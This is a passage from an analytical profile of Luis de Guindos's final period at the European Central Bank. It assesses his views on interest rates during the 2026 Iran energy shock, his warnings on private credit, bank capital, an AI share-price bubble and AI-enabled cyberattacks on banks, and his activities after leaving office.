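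Inflation then rose above 10% in 2022. The ECB did not raise rates until July of that year. "We were late to act", de Guindos told the *Financial Times* in a May 2026 interview. He blamed the delay partly on an overly academic debate about whether demand or supply was driving prices up.

The distinction does matter for policy. Higher interest rates deal with the cause when people are spending too much, but they cannot produce more gas when it is scarce, and a central bank may then do better to wait until the shock passes. De Guindos argued that the evidence rarely shows the cause in time, and that the ECB put off its decision while it debated the question.

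This can only be part of the explanation. In December 2021 the ECB's staff still expected inflation to average 3.2% in 2022 and fall below 2% in 2023. With that forecast, even a quick discussion would probably have ended in a decision to wait. The ECB had also promised to stop its net bond purchases before raising rates, which slowed it further. De Guindos mentioned neither point in the interview.

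He also says he was one of the first to argue that rates would have to rise and that inflation would last longer than the ECB had been saying. The claim has some basis, since in April 2022 he said publicly that a July rise was possible, when others on the Executive Board were still more cautious. But some national governors had called for higher rates before him, and he himself dates his hawkish period to 2022, when inflation had already been above target for months.

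His views on delay and unity are not easy to reconcile. After describing delay as the ECB's mistake in 2021 and 2022, he was asked whether Lagarde's search for consensus slowed decisions. He first said that it did not, then said that acting a month later was sometimes "a price worth paying" to show that the Council was united. He may be right, since the ECB serves 21 countries and a divided Council could lead people to suspect that national interests were deciding its policy.

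### Prudence during the war in Iran

The ECB kept raising rates until September 2023 and began cutting them in June 2024. The Portugal News (2026) reported that the bank had left them unchanged from July 2025. The deposit rate was 2% when war between the United States and Iran drove up energy prices in early 2026. On 30 April the Governing Council decided to wait, and de Guindos said he fully agreed.

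In May he argued for prudence because higher energy prices show up in inflation figures within weeks, while their effect on growth takes longer to appear. Households that pay more for fuel have less to spend on other things, and worried consumers cut back further. Weaker demand then restrains other prices. A central bank that looks only at the first inflation figures may raise rates just as the economy starts to slow.

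De Guindos argued that conditions had changed since 2021, when the ECB had waited and regretted it. In 2021 interest rates were negative, the ECB was buying bonds on a huge scale and the euro area's budget deficit had reached 7%. None of that was true in 2026. He added that wage claims had not risen meaningfully and that people's inflation expectations were stable. In his last interview, published by the ECB on the day he left office, he warned that the damage to growth could be greater than after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also thought it far from certain that a first rate rise would lead to a second.

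On 11 June, eleven days after he left, the Governing Council raised its rates by a quarter of a percentage point, taking the deposit rate to 2.25%. It was the first rise since 2023. The ECB's *Monetary policy decisions* (2026) called the decision "robust across a range of scenarios" for how the energy shock might develop. The Banque de France's *Monetary policy decisions* (2026) reports new staff forecasts of 3.0% inflation in 2026, 2.3% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028.

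This did not strictly contradict him, as he had asked the Council to wait for exactly those forecasts and had refused to say how he would vote. Later events weakened his argument. dpa-AFX's *ECB Holds Interest Rates Steady As Lagarde Decides To Leave* (2026) noted that the ECB raised rates again in September, and Euronews' *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (2026) reported at the end of October that inflation was close to double the 2% target. Weaker demand had not brought it down by then. Still, the decision he supported in April delayed a quarter-point rise by only six weeks. Interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so an earlier rise would have made almost no difference to inflation in October.

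De Guindos describes himself as having been in the middle, more of a hawk in 2022 and more inclined to prudence by the end. He cites Bloomberg's ranking of ECB policymakers, which also put him in the middle. That description fits his public positions better than the predictions of 2018 do. But outsiders build such rankings largely from speeches and interviews, and a vice-president tends to look like a centrist because he sits beside the president at press conferences, where both defend whatever the Council has decided. His position did move with inflation, and the state of the euro area's economy explains each of his known views on interest rates at least as well as loyalty to Spain or the PP does.

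On other subjects he spoke more openly as a Spaniard and was more political. In his last month he argued for a new Spanish seat on the board, criticised the rent controls of Spain's Socialist-led government and said it should have used its high tax revenues to cut the deficit further. He admitted to *El País* that national events influence everyone at the ECB, although they have to take a European view.

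### Leaving Frankfurt

Vujčić took over on 1 June 2026. He is the first Executive Board member from Central and Eastern Europe, according to the Croatian National Bank's *Governor Boris Vujčić Appointed Vice President of the European Central Bank* (2026). Spain lost the seat it had campaigned for in 2018. No rule reserves a seat for any country, but de Guindos expected Spain to return as other terms ended. He said that the presidency would be the best outcome, but that having any seat mattered more. On 29 October Lagarde announced that she would leave early, on 7 February, according to EconoTimes' *ECB holds deposit rate at 2.5% as Lagarde announces early departure* (2026). Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, had been the favourite to succeed her in *Financial Times* polls that spring.

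De Guindos became director of a new chair in European economic policy at Comillas University in Madrid. He was also to start at IESE in September as a "distinguished fellow", though he would not formally be a professor there, according to Ara's *Luis de Guindos joins the IESE business school* (2026). He had already ruled out a return to politics when *Expansión* asked him about it, and he joked that his time as minister had more than satisfied his vanity.

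He still takes part in public debate. In July he told a conference at Comillas that the EU's economy was more resilient than people usually think (Comillas published the remarks). In early October he and Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the PP president of the Madrid region, closed a congress of family businesses. VIA Empresa's *La radiografia econòmica de Luis de Guindos (exBCE), en 8 frases* (2026) found his analysis rigorous in tone, but said he had moved away from the neutrality of his ECB years and offered opinions towards the end.

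Later that month, at a consumer goods industry congress, he called immigration "indispensable" but insisted that it should be orderly and legal. Revista Ejecutivos' *Guindos defiende que la inmigración es "indispensable"* (2026) reported his claim that two thirds of economic growth was linked to it. In May, citing the ECB's calculations, he had put the share at more than half. Mercadal (2026), in *El exministro de Economía del PP, Luis de Guindos, defiende la inmigración*, contrasted his remarks with the PP's hardening line under its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo. Before leaving the ECB, he had already differed from the party over the government's plan to give legal status to undocumented immigrants. The PP opposed the plan, whereas de Guindos objected mainly to processing 500,000 or 600,000 people at once and would have preferred to do it continuously.

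## Warnings about financial risk, from private credit to artificial intelligence

De Guindos was one of more than twenty policymakers who set interest rates at the ECB, but financial stability was his own field. Financial stability means that banks and markets can absorb shocks and still lend, make payments and trade. The department for macroprudential policy and financial stability reported to him. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole, for instance by making every bank in a country build up capital during a credit boom. He did not supervise individual banks, which is the job of a separate Supervisory Board with its own chair. The Governing Council formally adopts that board's decisions.

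### The Review and the ECB's powers

De Guindos gave his warnings mainly through the Financial Stability Review, which the ECB publishes each May and November. ECB staff prepare it with a committee of officials from the EU's central banks. He signed the foreword, took reporters' questions and gave a preview each November at a bankers' conference in Frankfurt. In his last foreword, to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), he wrote that its purpose was to promote awareness of risks to the whole financial system. The Review does not oblige anyone to act. Apart from the foreword, it is the work of an institution, so his speeches and interviews are better evidence of his own views.

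The ECB can give orders to banks but to hardly anyone else.

| Who or what | What the ECB can do |
|---|---|
| Large banks | Set each bank's own capital requirement, demand plans and information, impose fines |
| Extra capital that national authorities require of banks | Raise the amount, but not lower it |
| Limits on the size of mortgages | Advise the national authorities |
| Investment funds, insurers and other non-banks | Recommend rules to regulators and lawmakers |
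| Government budgets | Comment |

Funds and governments, two of his most frequent subjects, were therefore largely beyond its reach.

### A trigger and its amplifiers

*Expansión* asked de Guindos in his last ECB interview which risk kept him awake at night. He declined to pick one, saying that a financial crisis never has a single cause because one problem triggers it and others amplify it. The risks he listed for 2026 were geopolitics, high market prices, governments with little room to spend, and doubts about private credit and private equity.

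The ECB's analysis that May followed the same pattern, starting with the war in the Middle East, which had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Higher energy prices raise inflation and slow growth, so investors become less willing to pay high prices for shares. Funds may then need cash quickly, because their own investors want to leave or because they face margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a trade loses money. They sell what they can, which pushes prices down further.

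Governments spent heavily in 2022 to shield households from energy bills. By 2026 several had large debts and growing defence budgets, and could not easily do it again. Euro area banks had only about 0.6% of their assets in the Middle East, but they could still suffer if customers struggled to repay loans or if non-banks withdrew the money they kept with banks.

Most of this did not happen in the next six months. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) of November, the first under Vujčić, reported that economic data had kept beating expectations between July and October, and credited oil reserves and optimism about artificial intelligence (AI). De Guindos's theory is hard to prove wrong, since a calm market may simply not have met its trigger yet. It is useful mainly as a guide to what regulators can fix. For example, they can make funds hold more cash in case of a war, even though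 they cannot prevent one.

In *Financial stability in the euro area* (2024), his speech to that year's Frankfurt conference, de Guindos warned that investors might start to demand more interest from heavily indebted governments. He returned to the subject in the next year's speech, *Financial stability in the euro area* (2025). By November 2026 long-term government borrowing costs were at their highest for years, partly because of inflation and partly because of worries about debt. Bond markets were still orderly, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Borrowing costs have moved in the direction he warned about, but there has been no debt crisis.

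He also said in 2025 that tariffs might leave banks with more bad loans. A year later the ECB still considered banks' loan quality to be sound.

### Private credit

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, without going through a bank or a public bond market. De Guindos told the Frankfurt conference that these funds and private equity funds, which buy companies outright, together held over €700 billion in the euro area in 2025. Banks held around €30 trillion. He said the sector was a concern despite its small size because it had several layers of borrowing, opaque valuations, and growing links with banks and insurers.

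Each layer of borrowing magnifies losses. Suppose an investor puts €25 million of his own money and €25 million of borrowed money into a fund. The fund borrows another €50 million and uses the €100 million to buy a company with €200 million of assets and €100 million of debt. If those assets lose an eighth of their value, or €25 million, the investor loses all of his own money.

Outsiders may not see a fund's losses for some time, because fund managers largely estimate the value of their loans and companies themselves. De Guindos had dealt with a similar problem at Spain's savings banks, which kept treating doubtful property loans as good. He said that borrowing, opacity and complex links could together turn a local shock into a general crisis, as they had in 2008, but he judged that the risk in the euro area was contained so far.

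Within months, private credit funds in the United States came under strain. Early in 2026, investors asked to withdraw large sums from funds that had lent heavily to software companies, whose business AI threatened to take. These requests often reached the funds' withdrawal limits. In May, the ECB still saw no danger from private markets to the euro area financial system as a whole. De Guindos had identified a real weakness without exaggerating it, although several other authorities were watching the same market.

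### Simpler bank rules, but no less capital

De Guindos told bankers in 2024 that "now is not the time to roll back hard-won regulatory progress". He held that position as the industry campaigned harder for looser rules, and it fits what he had seen in Spain, where weak banks could not cover their losses.

De Guindos accepted that bank rules had become too complicated. He chaired the task force behind the proposals that the ECB sent to the European Commission in December 2025, with the approval of all the euro area's central banks. These would merge several layers of extra capital into two, one that authorities could release in a downturn and one that they could not. They would also simplify the leverage rule, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets however safe those are, give more small banks a lighter regime, and reduce the duplicate information banks send to supervisors.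 The aim was to remove overlaps while keeping banks as strong as before.

Many banks also wanted the total to come down, arguing that they could then lend more. If a bank must hold €14 of capital for every €100 of loans, adjusted for risk, then €14 billion of capital supports €100 billion of lending. If the requirement fell to €13, the same capital would support almost €108 billion. Banks add that American rivals may gain an advantage if the United States loosens its rules and Europe doesn't.

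De Guindos replied in the *Expansión* interview that capital requirements were not restricting credit, and that solvent banks were one of Europe's few comparative advantages. The ECB's figures partly support him. Banks held much more capital than required in 2026, and their return on equity was nearly 10% in 2025. But banks like to keep a margin above the minimum, so a higher minimum can restrain lending even by a bank that comfortably meets it. Lowering the requirement would not oblige banks to lend more, though. They could pay the spare capital to shareholders instead, which would leave them with less for the next recession.

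De Guindos wanted governments to stay out of bank mergers. He thought the ECB should check that the combined bank would be solvent, competition authorities should protect customers, and the banks should decide the rest. A bank that operates in several countries can offset losses in one with profits in another, but only if its capital and cash can cross borders. When *Expansión* said that Germany and Spain had opposed mergers while calling for a closer banking union, he agreed that this was a contradiction and said it damaged the credibility of the whole project. He refused to take sides on BBVA's failed bid for Sabadell, which the Spanish government had resisted.

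Governments have reason to be cautious about cross-border bank mergers. Each country still guarantees its own banks' deposits, so a national scheme may have to pay if a foreign owner runs a local bank badly. De Guindos knew this well, and in 2024 he called the lack of a European deposit insurance scheme a critical gap. Creating one would do more to make such mergers acceptable than telling ministers not to interfere.

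### Artificial intelligence and share prices

The May 2024 Review, published while de Guindos was responsible for it, included a special feature on AI by ECB staff. They weighed the gains in efficiency against two main dangers: many financial firms could depend on a few suppliers, and similar models could lead firms to buy and sell at the same time.

His own best-known warning was about share prices. On 18 November 2024 he said that the growing concentration of American share values and profits in a few companies raised concerns about a possible "asset price bubble connected to artificial intelligence". The ECB used almost the same words in its Review two days later, as The Star's *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024) reported.

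A year later, in his speech of 17 November 2025, he said that markets were exposed to shocks to the big technology firms' AI business, but he left out the word "bubble". Later that month he told journalists that there was a risk of an "accident", according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV. He also said that companies were in better health than in the dotcom bubble of the 1990s, when investors bid up internet shares that later collapsed, and that the two periods were not directly comparable. Such warnings were common by then. The governor of Ireland's central bank made much the same point about American technology shares, according to Insurance Journal.

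An American crash would reach Europe mainly through investment funds. The ECB found that funds held by far the largest part of the euro area's investments in highly valued shares. Cyprus Mail's *Technology sector valuations raise concerns for euro area investors* (2026) noted that they also keep little cash. If American shares fell by 20%, a fund with €97 million in those shares and €3 million in cash would be worth €80.6 million. If investors then withdrew a tenth of that, the fund would owe them about €8 million and have to sell about €5 million of assets in a falling market. Funds may also sell European shares and bonds, which makes it more expensive for European companies to raise money.

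Banks own few of these shares themselves, but funds and other non-banks keep short-term money with banks and could withdraw it just when the banks needed it. Banks might lend less to hedge funds in response, and the hedge funds would then have to sell as well.

Households had €440 billion invested in the seven largest American technology companies, according to *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*, a news report on a post by five ECB economists. A 20% fall in those shares would directly cost them €88 billion. In the post, *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) wrote that American share prices were close to their highest level ever relative to long-run profits. They were most worried about a crash that coincided with wider instability, because central banks and governments had less room to limit the damage than they had after the dotcom bubble.

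Tobias Adrian of the IMF was calmer about prices. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Adrian (2026) said that the boom did not so far look like a classic bubble, because profits had kept exceeding forecasts and investors were still choosing between companies, buying chipmakers while selling software firms. De Guindos had told reporters something similar the previous November.

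Adrian worried more about debt. The largest technology companies were borrowing about half the money for their AI investment in credit markets, often on long terms, but the chips they bought might soon be obsolete. If cheaper models or competition between AI companies cut their profits, they would still be repaying the debt after the equipment had stopped being useful. De Guindos had concentrated on who owned the shares, and in his two November speeches he did not discuss how the AI companies were paying for their expansion.

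By the autumn of 2026 the AI boom was one of the ECB's chief concerns. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reported that Vujčić had described deals in which chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI laboratories that promise to buy their products in return. Such deals make it hard to tell how much independent demand there is. He expected leading American technology companies to invest a total of $5.5 trillion by 2030. New share listings were on course to pass their dotcom peak relative to the American economy. De Guindos had stressed the differences from the dotcom bubble, but the ECB now drew parallels with it, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

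Events have not settled who was right. After de Guindos's warning in 2024, American shares reached a series of record highs. Software shares fell sharply in early 2026, and markets fell again after the American midterm elections that November. Vujčić called the later falls a reminder to be cautious about AI valuations, as eNCA's *ECB warns of market risks if AI boom stalls* (2026) reported. There has been no general crash. De Guindos never said when one would come, so the gains since 2024 don't refute him, but an investor who sold when he first mentioned a bubble would have missed large gains.

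### Artificial intelligence and cyberattacks

On 27 May 2026, four days before he left office, de Guindos told reporters that banks had to spend more on defending themselves against AI. The immediate reason was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find flaws in software. Reuters reported that the ECB had been questioning banks for weeks about their defences. Euro area banks had no access to Mythos, and the day before, the ECB had brought them together to hear from an American bank that did.

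De Guindos told *Expansión* that frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, find software flaws faster and more accurately, and are dangerous in the wrong hands. Banks are exposed because many run on old software with undiscovered flaws. Once someone finds a flaw, the bank has to correct it, test the correction and install it without interrupting payments. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so a model that speeds up the search leaves banks less time for repairs. De Guindos wanted the ECB itself to invest more too.

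He insisted that small banks had to spend as well as large ones. Adrian gave a good reason for this at Sintra a month later, saying that attackers often look for the weakest link and that the most sophisticated firms have the best tools and staff. But a European bank that could not use Mythos would have had to find its own flaws with weaker tools, however much it spent.

The ECB soon made his advice a requirement. That summer it ordered banks to submit plans by 31 October for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks, according to FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans*. No such attack has yet caused the financial crisis in the euro area that the ECB feared.

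In a speech in Venice in June, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, called for international rules on AI modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Next Web (2026) called the comparison unprecedented for someone in her post. Her proposal that governments agree on limits went much further than de Guindos's request that banks protect themselves. It addresses who obtains the most dangerous models, which no bank can control. But software is far easier to copy and hide than uranium, and an agreement would take years to negotiate. Until then, banks would need the defences de Guindos had asked for.

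He was optimistic about AI overall, telling *Expansión* that it could raise productivity and growth and cut costs, and would "produce more winners than losers". He did not say who the losers would be or why he thought so. Central bankers meeting at Sintra a month after he left office were less sure. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) described a consensus that AI could disrupt everything from labour markets to bank lending, and create problems they could not yet imagine.

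De Guindos's public remarks on AI seem to have stayed within economics and finance. His comment about models falling into the wrong hands comes closest to a wider concern, but he was talking about banks' computer systems. He does not appear to have discussed whether people could lose control of advanced AI, or its use in weapons.
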